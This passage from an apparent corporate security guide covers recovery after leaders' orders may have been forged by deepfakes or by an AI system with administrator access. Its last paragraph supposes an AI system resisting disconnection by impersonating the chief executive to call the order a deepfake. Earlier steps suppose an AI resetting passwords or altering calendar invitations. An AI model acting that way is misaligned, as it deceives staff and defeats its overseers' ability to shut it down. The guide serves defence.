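2. **Gather known people in person.** The chief executive, the chair, the chief lawyer and the finance director meet in one room without devices. At least two people who have known each of them for years confirm who they are. They arrange the meeting by personal telephone or by sending someone to the door, because an AI system could read or change a calendar invitation.
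3. **Tell the bank.** The bank has the best chance of stopping recent payments in the first hours, so one person should contact it while the others are still gathering. That person uses a number from a printed card and a contact who already knows them, since the bank also has to rule out an impostor.
4. **Reissue credentials from a trusted starting point.** The group starts with a new computer that the company's systems have never managed. It first takes back the administrator accounts, then replaces leaders' signing keys in front of witnesses. If it replaced the leaders' passwords first, an AI system with administrator access could simply reset them again.
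5. **Review orders back to the last confirmed date.** This is the latest date up to which leaders have confirmed all of the important orders in person. The group first checks orders that changed access, contact details or approval rules, because these could have made other false orders possible. It then checks large payments, followed by a sample of the rest.
6. **Tell the authorities and everyone who relied on the orders.** Depending on what the review finds, these may include the police, regulators, the insurer, suppliers and staff.

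Nobody should reissue credentials by phone during this work. Google Cloud warns that attackers already call help desks using executives' cloned voices to obtain their real credentials. A company that has just announced that all its leaders need new passwords would be an ideal target. According to Help Net Security, the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts began with a ten-minute call to the help desk and cost an estimated $100 million.

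The company also needs a believable way to tell staff what has happened. If some of the chief executive's recent videos were fake, another video from her would not reassure staff. She could tell managers in person at a meeting, and they could tell their teams face to face. At a company with offices in several countries, a known person could travel to each office, or the group could use a contact there whom it has already verified. This takes longer, which is another reason to keep routine work going.

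Regular audits make recovery faster even when they find nothing, because the group can start its review from the last confirmed date. If the company last checked its important orders in September and the doubt arises in December, the group has three months of orders to examine. If nobody has ever checked them, the group may have to go back to the day the AI system was installed.

### False claims that a real order was fake

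Once people know that orders can be forged, they can also deny real ones. An employee who ignored an instruction might say it looked like a deepfake. A chief executive who regrets buying a factory might claim that she never approved the purchase. An outsider could ring several departments to say that all the morning's orders were false, in order to stop work. Legal scholars call the general problem the "liar's dividend", because liars benefit when people know that convincing fakes exist.

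Most denials could be wrong even if few people lie. Suppose one order in 2,000 is false and leaders always deny the false ones, but they also deny one real order in 500 because they have forgotten it or regret it. Then only about 20% of the denied orders will be false. The company should therefore investigate a denial without assuming it is true.

A denial is also an instruction to stop or reverse something, so it needs the same checks as the original order. If a caller who sounds like the chief executive denies ordering a payment, the finance director can hold it briefly while he calls the chief executive back. He should not send the money somewhere else based on the call alone.

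Records made at the time are the best protection against a dishonest denial. If the chief executive signed an order on her own device, the signature is strong evidence that she approved it, although she could claim that somebody stole the device. That claim is harder to believe if she never reported a theft and the finance director noted a callback to her personal mobile in which she stated the amount. The company can also ask each leader to sign a printed list of their important orders every month. The chief executive would then have to dispute an order within weeks, before she knew whether the factory was a success. Her silence would not be enough, because auditors do not rely on silence.

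An employee who honestly doubts an order should be able to delay carrying it out without punishment, but he has to report the doubt at once. Someone who says nothing for three weeks and mentions deepfakes only when his manager asks about the missing work has a much weaker excuse. The procedure also limits deliberate disruption, because each delay applies to one order and a second person reviews it quickly. Only the two named people can stop irreversible actions across the company, so a single anonymous call can't stop them.

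An AI system could protect itself by falsely denying that an order was real. If the chief executive ordered staff to disconnect it, the system could email them from her account to say that the order was a deepfake. Orders that reduce an AI system's access should therefore take effect immediately, while staff check who gave them. If such an order turns out to be fake, the company can reconnect the system after losing a few hours' use of it. Where a sudden disconnection would be dangerous, as with software that runs hospital equipment, the company needs a manual procedure that staff have already practised.
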